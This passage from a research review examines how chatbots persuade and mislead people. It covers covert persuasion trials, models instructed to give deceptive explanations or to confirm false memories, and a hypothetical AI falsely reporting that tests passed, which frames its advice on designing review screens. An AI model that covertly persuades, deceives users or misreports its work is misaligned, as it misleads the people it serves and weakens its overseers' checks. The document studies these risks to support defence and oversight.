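In all these trials, researchers recruited people for a conversation that few would have started themselves. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion during ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and 3,160 American voters used it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against those participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

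Eight weeks of hidden arguments shifted participants' views by 0.034 standard deviations. A second group used an unaltered chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation as part of a survey, which shifted their views by 0.36 standard deviations. If people had voted on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have changed about 21% of votes. The hidden arguments would have changed about 1%, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

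The models themselves don't explain this result, since both shifted people's views on basic income by more than half a standard deviation in a separate survey. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Velez and colleagues cite it as finding that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models tended to be the most persuasive.

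The hidden arguments failed partly because many participants never saw them. Four in ten never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Assignment to the hidden-persuasion group raised the share of people who saw the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those it reached was about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.51). That is still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants also noticed a difference in the altered chatbot, which they rated as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to recommend.

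There is a strong case against expecting chatbots to swing elections by stealth. People rarely raise the subject with them. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. A company that made its chatbot argue more often or more forcefully would be easier to catch.

Voters were protected from hidden arguments because they rarely encountered them, but this protection is weaker where people have to discuss the subject. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk about social media and gave some of them a chatbot with a hidden instruction to present it favourably. Those participants' views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. An engineer who checks an AI system's reports is in a similar position and lacks the voters' protection, because reading about the subject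 of those reports is her job.

### Two routes to a changed mind

None of these numbers shows how chatbots change people's minds. Suppose a chatbot tells a driver that a congestion charge cut asthma cases in one city by 15%, and he becomes more willing to support a charge in his own. On the Spinozan model, he accepted the figure when he understood it and did not go on to reject it. But he may instead have considered the figure and judged it probably right because it was so precise. This second route is persuasion by apparent evidence, and it works whether or not the figure is correct.

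The two routes lead to different predictions about when a chatbot will succeed.

| | If people accept claims automatically | If apparent evidence persuades them | What trials have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare assertion or passing mention | Should be enough | Should do little | Does little |
| More factual claims | Larger effect | Larger effect | Usually a larger effect |
| Dialogue instead of one message | No gain from dialogue as such | A gain if it makes the evidence more relevant | Mixed, with some gain in the largest trial |
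| Learning about the source | Little change | A smaller effect if people learn a reason for distrust | No change from an AI label; about half the effect after a warning in politics |
| A second task or time pressure | Larger effect | Smaller effect, unless it stops people thinking of objections | Untested |
| Implausible claims | Work as well as plausible ones | Work less well | Untested |

We can't tell which route is right from the number of factual claims, because both would produce the same result. A reader who automatically accepts every figure will accept more figures as they read more.

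### Assertions without facts

A better test is to remove the evidence and leave the assertion. Costello and colleagues instructed one version of their chatbot to persuade people without facts or reasoning. It still told them their conspiracy theory was false, and it used more stories and appeals to empathy than the ordinary version. Belief fell by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the ordinary version.

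In separate comparisons, the researchers also roughly halved the length of the chatbot's replies, presented the conversation as a debate, and told the chatbot to inform people instead of persuading them. None of these changes made a detectable difference, but each comparison could have missed a difference smaller than 6 or 7 points.

Facts mattered in the election trials too. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, told Polskie Radio that the effect in Poland fell by 78% when they stopped the model from referring to facts. In Canada, a chatbot supporting the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 7.2 points with facts and 2.5 without. But Lin and colleagues found that removing facts made no reliable difference to vote choice for the winning candidate, Mark Carney, or for either Polish candidate.

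If understanding a claim were enough to make people believe it, telling participants "your theory is false" should have worked about as well without evidence as with it. A defender of automatic belief can reply that participants were already about 80% confident in their theories, so they quickly rejected the bare assertion, but they accepted the chatbot's facts because they knew nothing that contradicted them. This reply is reasonable, but it implies that mere exposure to a claim isn't enough to change a settled belief. On this account, people automatically accept the facts but still have to infer from them that their theory is false.

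The hidden arguments about basic income were closer to mere exposure, and they had little effect. Participants whose earlier conversations had more openings for the subject later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but the effect on them was no larger. But the sentences that mentioned basic income came to only about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Among people whose conversations had an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours of the study, the estimated effect on those who encountered the argument was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. People's own behaviour determined who was in this comparison, so it isn't properly randomised. Still, brief mentions may have some effect that soon wears off, much as the effect of repetition does.

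### More claims, and more false ones

In their 2025 trial, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight instructions. Telling a model to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their experiences as some political canvassers do, shifted opinions less than simply telling it to be persuasive. Across the eight instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.3 points.

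The contest with debaters supports the same conclusion. Unrestricted AI systems wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to roughly the length and speed of a debater's replies, it made about 12 such claims, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

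But most of these comparisons are between whole conditions, which usually differ in more than the number of claims. The short replies about conspiracy theories contained 18 claims and the ordinary ones 26, yet the short replies reduced belief by at least as much. A few facts that address a person's own reasons may change belief as much as a long list does. Facts may also be less useful for prompting action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but according to the debater contest study, which cites it, conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to act.

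More troubling, the most persuasive models were also less accurate. In the 2025 trial, the researchers used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims, and professional fact-checkers who rated a sample largely agreed with the model's ratings. The researchers then estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions, training and personal information. The last two rows of this table are the number of claims multiplied by the share that were accurate or inaccurate.

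| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | about 0.9 | about 6.6 |
| Accurate claims per conversation | about 4.7 | about 15.5 |

Someone talking to the most persuasive chatbot would hear about three times as many accurate claims as usual and seven times as many inaccurate ones.

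The falsehoods don't seem to make these chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate but it was no more persuasive. Training another set of models on successful conversations made them more accurate without making them less persuasive. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* also found that accuracy didn't predict persuasiveness. A more likely explanation for the falsehoods is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

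If so, the trade-off isn't inevitable, and a model that knows more could make many claims without making more errors. The 2026 contest gives this some support, because certain models were more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were much less accurate.

In the contest, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were wrong (a correlation of .05). The Spinozan model would lead us to expect this, but so would the simpler explanation that people couldn't check an unfamiliar statistic in the middle of a conversation and gave it the benefit of the doubt.

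### Conversation and relevance

On the evidence account, dialogue should persuade people more than a fixed message does if it lets a chatbot find out their reasons and answer them. Hackenburg and colleagues report that in the 2025 trial, reading a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 shifted opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by 3.6 points more. But some of that gain may come from the conversation's length, since it can contain more information than a 200-word message.

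Other studies found less benefit from interaction. When Costello and colleagues replaced the conversation about a conspiracy theory with a single message answering the participant's reasons, the message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message on controversial American issues.

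Tailoring messages to a person's age, politics and other characteristics has mostly done little to make AI more persuasive. GPT-4 seemed to benefit from such information in the early debates, but in the much larger 2025 trial, tailoring by several methods added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. A person's demographic group is a poor guide to which fact would change her mind. Her reasons for holding a view are more useful, and the conspiracy chatbot had them both when it wrote a single message and when it held a conversation.

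### Labels and warnings

Since August 2026, a European Union rule has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested such a label on 1,500 British adults. A version of GPT-5.6 argued for one of 60 policies, which the researchers had chosen because earlier conversations had shifted opinion on them. The model raised support by 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with one.

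This result seems to fit automatic acceptance, which predicts that knowing the source changes little, but it is weak evidence about whether the source matters. At least 98% of participants in every group, including the unlabelled one, knew they had talked to a chatbot, so the label gave them almost no new information. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a study in which people rated the same arguments as less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI, though people may still be moved by an argument they rate as weak.

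A third group saw the label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which told it to argue for the policy and to hide that it was doing so. In this group, support rose by only 6.3 points. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports a similar reduction from a more general warning that someone can instruct a language model to persuade and that it may present information selectively. In two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to GPT-4.1 or Grok 4.5, warnings cut the change in people's views by 48%. Telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable further difference.

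Announcing the chatbot's aim had much less effect for conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 9.1 points when Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, and by 10.9 points in the ordinary version. This difference could easily have been due to chance.

Both results make sense if people treat what a chatbot tells them as evidence. On a political question with good arguments on both sides, a one-sided advocate can leave out the arguments for the other side, so its facts are weaker evidence once people know it is doing this. The evidence against most popular conspiracy theories is much more one-sided, so an honest advocate has less to leave out. People seem to respond to what a warning implies about the evidence, roughly as a sensible reader gives less weight to a warehouse owner's denial.

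However, the warnings don't settle whether people have to accept a claim at first or only do so by default. People who saw the chatbot's instructions reported arguing against it more in their heads, which they could have done whether or not they had first accepted its claims. Half of the effect remained even though participants had read the chatbot's instruction to deceive them. Some of this remaining effect may be reasonable, since a biased speaker can still tell someone a true and relevant fact, but we can't tell from these trials how much.

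### Busy readers and implausible claims

Nobody seems to have run an AI persuasion trial in which some participants were distracted by also having to remember digits or respond to tones. This is a serious gap, because the effect of distraction is central to the case for automatic belief, and people often read AI-generated text while doing something else.

The closest thing to a test of whether cognitive load makes AI more persuasive comes from the debater contest, where slowing the AI down weakened its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid replies may act as a cognitive load, giving people less chance to think of objections. But slowing the AI down also removed two-thirds of its claims, so either change could explain the weaker effect. The researchers also point out that opinions people form with little thought usually fade faster, whereas the AI's effect lasted at least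 as well as the human persuaders'. A proper test would give everyone the same text and distract only some of them.

The other untested prediction concerns plausibility. The finding that inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones doesn't test it, because an inaccurate claim can still be plausible. For example, a wrong figure for the cost of a policy looks much like the right one. Researchers could test the prediction by having chatbots use claims that other people had already rated as plausible or implausible, while keeping the number and relevance of the claims the same.

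Nearly all the trials also asked people what they thought about the issue or candidate, but not whether they believed each of the chatbot's claims. A driver might come to support a congestion charge while doubting the 15% figure, or believe the figure and still oppose the charge. Belief in individual claims matters more when someone is checking an AI system's report, because they have to judge each claim correctly.

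## Whether readers catch false statements in fluent AI text

Most people use chatbots that haven't been instructed to persuade them, but the well-written answers they get are sometimes wrong. Suppose a woman asks whether her father needs medication for his high blood pressure, and she believes the chatbot when it falsely says that 80% of patients with the condition don't need it.

If acceptance is compulsory, she accepted the claim as soon as she understood it, and then failed to reject it. But she may also have trusted the chatbot by default, because nearly everything it had told her before was right. The answer may have been so easy to read that it felt true. Or she may have thought hard about it without knowing enough medicine to see the mistake. More time would help her if she had failed to reject the claim, but it would do little if she lacked the knowledge to check it.

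### Health claims in three formats

The blood pressure claim comes from an experiment by Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*. They showed 405 people four short texts in Polish. The text about blood pressure and one promoting urine therapy were false. The two true texts said that warm foot baths can help bring down a fever and that vitamin C doesn't prevent infections. Each participant saw all four as screenshots of an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum discussion, and rated them from 1 (definitely not credible) to 5 (definitely credible).

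| Format | True texts | False texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format made no detectable difference to how credible readers found the true texts. They found the false ones more credible in a ChatGPT conversation than in an article (p < .001), and more credible still on a forum (p = .032), so the advantage over articles wasn't unique to AI.

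Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero introduce the study with Gilbert's model, and consider the stress and time pressure typical of looking up health information online. They don't mention that guessing could explain Gilbert's results, or any of the experiments that count against his model. They also call Levine's truth-default theory an extension of automatic acceptance, though it is a rival to the version in which acceptance is compulsory.

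The experiment doesn't test the model either, because nobody hurried or distracted the participants, and they gave their ratings after reading each text. If understanding a claim includes accepting it, they accepted the same claims in every format, and the ratings must differ because they then rejected the claims more readily in some formats than in others. On average they doubted the false texts, since all three ratings are below the scale's midpoint of 3. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero cite a meta-analysis, with more than 190,000 participants, in which people rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. That fits poorly with a theory in which rejection is the difficult step.

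Their explanation is that conversational answers seem credible because they are fluent. But they matched the texts as closely as they could in length, structure and content, so the ChatGPT version can't have been much easier to read. Trust in the apparent source is a better explanation, at least for the forum, where a username suggested that the writer had medical expertise. It explains the ChatGPT result less well. If people had learned to trust ChatGPT from its record, frequent users of language models should have found its texts more credible, and they didn't (r = .01). The study used only two false texts, so the whole pattern could also depend on something peculiar to urine therapy or blood pressure.

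Labeling a text as AI-generated can also make people doubt it. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* reports that people doubt these headlines even when they are true or written by a person. The Debrief describes a study in which an AI label seemed to help misinformation and harm correct scientific information. Readers' doubts about labeled text therefore don't fall mainly on the false statements.

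### Confidence in wrong answers

When a language model answers a question, it assigns a probability to each possible answer, and these probabilities are a fairly good guide to whether its answer is right. Users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with people's estimates based on the text. Participants saw trivia questions and multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct.

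The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Someone who rated answers at random would score 50%.

| Model and type of question | Using the model's own probabilities | Using people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 78% | 59% |

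So people could tell right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated how often the models were right.

This overconfidence may partly reflect the choice of questions. The researchers had picked the multiple-choice questions to include many that the models found hard, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of the set right and PaLM 2 only 50%. People who had reasonably learned to trust chatbots on easier questions would have given ratings that were too high here, though the same ratings might have suited the questions they normally ask. The poor scores in the table need another explanation, because people who tend to give high ratings can still rate right answers higher than wrong ones.

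In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations, depending on the model, and 24 to 34 for short ones. People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. But the long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People scored 54% with long explanations, and 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

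Fluency doesn't explain this well, since a hundred words aren't easier to read than nine. People may take a long explanation as a sign that its author knows the subject, which is often true of human authors. But a language model can write a long explanation just as easily for a wrong answer.

Lack of knowledge explains more. After rating each multiple-choice answer, participants chose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions, so they would have done slightly better by always choosing the model's answer. Paying more attention would not have fixed this, because most of them didn't know the subjects.

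In the study, people's confidence in an answer also fell sharply when it began "I am not sure". This seems to be evidence against compulsory acceptance, but a Spinozan could reply that people accepted this statement too, and were less confident in the answer because they believed the model was unsure.

The models are now old, and current ones would get many more of these questions right. That should reduce overconfidence, but it wouldn't give readers any more of the knowledge they need to find the remaining errors.

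### Whether a citation leads anyone to check

An answer can also gain credibility from its sources. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied the detail and tone of AI answers in an experiment with 304 Americans. The detailed answers contained more facts, statistics and references to sources. Detailed answers with a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident answers also shifted people's ratings, but were less likely to make them change sides.

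A reader may therefore trust an answer more because it names the Encyclopaedia Britannica, whether or not she looks anything up there. Wu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were more receptive to answers with sources, and more likely to verify an answer if it contained a phrase such as "I'm not sure". So if a false answer is confident and cites a source, a reader may be more receptive to it and less likely to check it, even though opening the source might expose the error. These experiments are better evidence of how citations affect trust than of how often people open them.

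Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero describe research in which people who searched online to check false news stories became more likely to believe them, mainly because they relied on poor sources. Searches that reused the story's words returned worse results. A reader who pastes a chatbot's false claim into a search engine may have the same problem.

### False explanations

Steyvers and colleagues tested models that were meant to answer correctly. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) instead used GPT-3 to produce deliberately wrong explanations. Participants rated headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw a verdict from the AI system and could then revise their rating. Some saw only "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw an explanation. Half of the verdicts were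 wrong, which participants learned only at the end.

One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The false explanation said that the organisation was launching a nationwide bus tour with stops in Raleigh and other cities.

Among the 589 people who rated headlines in Danry (2025), a false verdict with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a false explanation raised it by another 0.32 (p = .009). The verdict alone accounted for more than two-thirds of the combined effect.

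Bare verdicts had more influence on people who said they trusted AI, which fits a default of trust. The additional effect of an explanation didn't depend detectably on trust, but it did depend on whether the explanation was logically valid. Some of the false explanations were also invalid, meaning the verdict wouldn't follow even if the explanation were true. People believed false headlines less after invalid explanations than after valid ones, by 0.35 points (p = .02), which is about as large as the average effect of adding an explanation.

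This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people accept explanations without evaluating them. They seem to have evaluated what they could. Anyone can notice that a bus tour isn't an Abort-a-Palooza, but few people know offhand whether there was a bus tour. People who rated their knowledge of a headline's subject more highly were more likely to believe a false headline after a false explanation (p = .02). Nobody tested what they actually knew, so they may have overestimated it.

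Facts can be hard to check even for researchers. The study's table of examples lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and labels the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so both labels are wrong. This error doesn't affect the results for headlines.

The study also found that false explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, which is the result its title refers to. But Danry and colleagues hadn't preregistered this comparison, and they counted rating changes in either direction. A participant who already doubts a false headline has more room to change her rating when a false explanation contradicts her than when an honest one agrees with her. False explanations could therefore produce larger changes without being more convincing.

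*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed 67 people for a month and tested them with and without help from a chatbot. Talking to the chatbot reduced their belief in misinformation, but the practice gave them no lasting ability to spot it themselves. The sample is small, but the result is what we would expect if people had relied on the chatbot's knowledge without retaining it.

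### Remembering what a chatbot added

The engineer does know something about her software, and the participants in the next two experiments had seen or read the truth only minutes before an AI system contradicted it.

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Most of them then answered 25 yes-or-no questions about it, five of which contained a false statement. One question was whether there was a security camera outside the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", though the robbers had arrived on foot.

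Some participants answered these questions in an online survey, and others answered them for a chatbot that followed a script. For a third group, a language model instructed to agree and elaborate also replied to each answer. If someone said there had been a camera, the chatbot told her she was correct and that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. A control group skipped the questions. Everyone then took a memory test and repeated it a week later. The table shows the percentage of the five falsehoods that people remembered as real.

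| Group | Straight away | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The false memories from the agreeable chatbot lasted, but the control group's memories also got worse. The difference between these two groups fell from about 26 percentage points to about 16.

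The scripted chatbot did no worse than the survey (p = .594), so putting the questions in a chat window made no detectable difference. The increase came when the chatbot told people that their mistakes were right. If understanding a false detail were enough for people to believe it, all three groups should have done about equally badly, unless the praise stopped some of them from rejecting the detail later. Trust explains the result more directly, because participants thought they were talking to a police chatbot, so its agreement looked like evidence. But the replies also repeated each falsehood and made it more vivid, so familiarity may have contributed. An ordinary chatbot wouldn't have instructions to confirm every answer, so 36.4% is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

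In a later experiment by much the same team, reported in *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article and then either read an AI-generated summary of it, discussed it with a chatbot, or did neither. Half of the summaries and half of the chatbots mixed false points in with the true ones. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, the articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development and shoplifting in Britain, and the model was GPT-4o.

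People who had talked to the misleading chatbot remembered more false points and fewer true ones than any other group. It is less clear whether the misleading summary increased false memories. The abstract reports that it did, but Hedrih writes that the increase was too small to rule out chance. Each group had only 36 people.

Participants in this test had to say whether a point had appeared in the original article, and they could answer "unsure". Someone who said that it had may have remembered the point correctly but forgotten that it came from the chatbot. They could make this mistake about the source whether or not they had accepted the point automatically. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot were also less confident in their memories, which looks more like confusion than firm belief. Confusion could still lead someone to repeat a falsehood and attribute it to the article.

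Neither experiment shows that chatbots distort memory more than people do. For that, researchers would need a human interviewer who made the same errors.

### The same falsehood in new words

A chatbot may repeat a mistake to the same user on another day, or to millions of others who then post it online. This repetition could make the mistake seem more credible, even if the wording changes.

Nobody seems to have tested what happens when one chatbot repeats a falsehood across several conversations. The closest experiment is a study of propaganda, *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a version of ChatGPT paraphrase false posts from two American disinformation campaigns, one about the 2020 election and one about COVID-19. They showed 1,200 people a set of paraphrases, a set of identical posts or a set of unrelated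 ones.

Neither set of false posts clearly raised belief. On a six-point scale, the paraphrases raised belief in the exact claim by 0.13 points, but the true effect could have been zero (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.29). People who read the paraphrases did think more of the public agreed with the campaign's story (p = .022).

This study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Bowes and Fazio found for conspiracy claims, so its null result doesn't rule out an effect of repetition. Participants also strongly doubted the claims (average rating about 2.5), and many had heard them before. In an unplanned analysis, the paraphrases increased belief in the exact claim more among Republicans, who found it more plausible to begin with (p = .046).

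People read the false posts several times and still mostly disbelieved them, so these results don't support the idea that understanding a claim compels people to accept it. They fit better with an effect of fluency, which shifts ratings slightly. People can also come to believe a claim because many others seem to agree with it. This may matter more for AI-generated text, because ten versions of one claim can look like ten independent opinions.

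Repetition may increase belief somewhat more when the statements come from a chatbot than when they come from anonymous posts. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports that repetition also makes people trust the source of a statement more. *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News* cites evidence that repeated claims seem truer even when labeled "uncertain", for example, so a chatbot's disclaimer may not prevent the effect. But *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* found no effect of repetition among people who had read advertising claims with accuracy in mind. An engineer checking reports should be more like these people than like someone scrolling through posts.

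### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Across these experiments, readers' lack of knowledge and their default trust explain more of the missed false statements than automatic belief does. Both become more of a problem as AI systems improve.

Suppose a reader can't check every answer, so she checks the ones she finds least convincing. Suppose also that she is as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as the people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, and that ratings of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. If she checks 20% of the right answers, she will then also check about 30% of the wrong ones. The table shows what she finds in 1,000 answers.

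| Answers that are right | Wrong answers | Wrong answers she checks | Right answers she checks | Checks for each error found | Errors she misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 150 | 100 | 1.7 | 350 |
| 90% | 100 | 30 | 180 | 7 | 70 |
| 99% | 10 | 3 | 198 | 67 | 7 |

Most of her suspicions are justified with the least accurate system, but with the most accurate one, an answer that looks wrong to her is still right more than 98% of the time. If she is sensible, she will learn to distrust her suspicions. After fifty checks that find no errors, she will probably check less often, and she will then miss more than seven of the ten errors.

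She is still much better off with the accurate system, which leaves her with 7 false beliefs instead of 350, even though each error is harder to catch. The accurate system is more dangerous only if people also use it for decisions where a single error can do great harm, or if they stop relying on other safeguards.

Her trust may also come from asking about topics where false statements are rarer. *New sources of inaccuracy* points out that the rate of false statements varies a great deal by topic. In one test on scientific topics with a broad consensus, only 0.6% of the references ChatGPT gave were made up, far below earlier estimates. If she has used a chatbot mainly for such topics, she has good evidence that it is reliable on them, but much less evidence that it is reliable about a recent court case or her own company's software.

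People tend to generalise anyway. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of expecting a friend who is finicky about grammar to be good at constructing sentences too. Such inferences about human experts are usually right. But a language model can answer a difficult question correctly and get a simpler one wrong, and the wrong answer will be just as well written.

The engineer has even fewer clues than this reader. A false report that the tests passed contains no bad logic or implausible facts, and it may match a true report word for word except for the change number. If one report in a thousand is false and she reads forty a day, she will see a false one about every five working weeks.

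## Designing the screens and procedures for checking AI

Since the engineer can't recognise a false test report by reading it closely, whether she catches it depends on what else her screen shows and what she must do before she can press "approve". Research on belief suggests changes to both. Researchers have tested some of these changes with people checking AI output, but mostly with paid volunteers who spent about an hour or less on unfamiliar questions. There is very little evidence about professionals who check the same system every day.

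### Marking what nobody has checked

If reviewers can flag only false claims, the claims they checked and found true look the same on the screen as those they never checked. Gilbert's library that tags only fiction has the same problem. Unchecked claims can therefore pass as true even if Spinoza was wrong that people automatically believe what they understand.

When some false headlines carry a warning, news readers seem to trust the unlabelled ones more because they assume that these passed a fact check. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes this finding, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. According to *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021), the effect weakens if some verified headlines carry a "true" label.

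Labels that show only how something was made can have a similar side effect. In a study described in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in false claims that came with those images. They also made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with AI-generated ones.

A checking screen needs a mark for "not checked" as well as for "true" and "false". In Nadarevic and Bell's advertising experiment, participants remembered badges much better than the lack of one, so a visible "not checked" badge might be easier to remember than a blank. Nobody seems to have tried this with people reviewing AI output.

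An invented example shows how much the mark could matter. Suppose an AI system writes a report with 200 claims, 20 of them false. A reviewer has time to examine 120 of the claims, and she catches 90% of the false ones among them. If errors are equally common in the claims she examines and the ones she doesn't, she examines 12 false claims, catches about 11 and misses about 1. The other 8 are among the 80 claims she never examined. If unexamined claims pass by default, about 9 errors get through.

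Now suppose the screen marks the 80 claims "not checked" and sends them to a second reviewer, who checks them all and is just as good at catching errors. He misses about 1 of the 8 errors, so about 2 get through in total.

This calculation assumes that the first reviewer is honest about which claims she examined, and that the second is no more tired or trusting than she is. If he also examined only 60% of his share, about 5 errors would get through. The calculation also leaves out true claims that either reviewer wrongly rejects. The improvement comes from examining more claims, so the first reviewer could do as well alone if she had time for all 200. The mark helps by showing that 80 claims still need to be examined in a report that would otherwise look finished.

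### Warnings and corrections that stay with a claim

A warning can come before a claim, alongside it or after it. If people accept claims by default, an early warning might make them more careful, but a general one doesn't tell them which claim to doubt. A verdict after the claim may be easier to remember, as Nadarevic and Fazio found with fact checks of product claims. People don't have to remember a warning that stays on the screen.

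Some evidence supports the last of these for AI advice. In an experiment reported in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images. The experiment compared a disclaimer that stayed on the screen, highlighting of words in which the model had low confidence, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. *PaperTrail* (2026), which reviews research on the same three measures, reports that simple, persistent disclaimers can be effective. The other two reduced overreliance, but they often slowed people down and didn't reliably help them follow the AI when it was right and ignore it when it was wrong.

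No one seems to have tested when the same warning works best for reviewers of AI output, but the memory research suggests putting the verdict directly after the claim and keeping it in view until the reviewer has decided.

The verdict on a claim should also be shown wherever the claim appears again. Pennycook and colleagues found that repetition made false headlines seem more accurate, even when they were labeled "disputed" the first time and unlabeled the second. If the engineer's colleague flags a test report as false, the afternoon summary and the release checklist should show the flag wherever they repeat the claim.

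Specific labels work better than vague ones. In the research on headlines, a "rated false" label lowered belief in false news more than a general warning did, and the general warning also lowered belief in true news. Who issues the label may matter less. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) found that warnings reduced trust in false information whether they came from an AI system, the platform, fact-checkers or other users. The AI warnings were slightly more effective overall, which would be a problem if the AI system often labelled the wrong items.

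Corrections seem to work better when they include what happened instead, so a screen could have a box where anyone who rejects a claim enters the correct one. This, too, is untested with people reviewing AI output. Finding out what is true usually takes longer than finding out that a claim is false, and a reviewer who can't leave the box empty may guess.

### Showing where a system is unsure

A system that can identify its doubtful claims could flag them for the reviewer. The wording of the flag matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier finding that "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective.

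Their own experiment compared more detailed displays. They gave 192 Americans who had university degrees but didn't work in medicine eight difficult medical questions, along with answers from GPT-4o mini. Four of the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw either an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red highlighting on uncertain words. Everyone could open links in the answer or search the web.

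None of the displays made people more accurate. People answered 66% of the questions correctly without a display and between 62% and 65% with one. Highlighting uncertain words raised their agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The diagram reduced checking. People who saw it opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those without a display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%.

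Highlighting a few words may make the rest of an answer look safer, much as warnings on some headlines make the unmarked ones look safer. People may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking the answers themselves. One participant who saw it didn't verify answers because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

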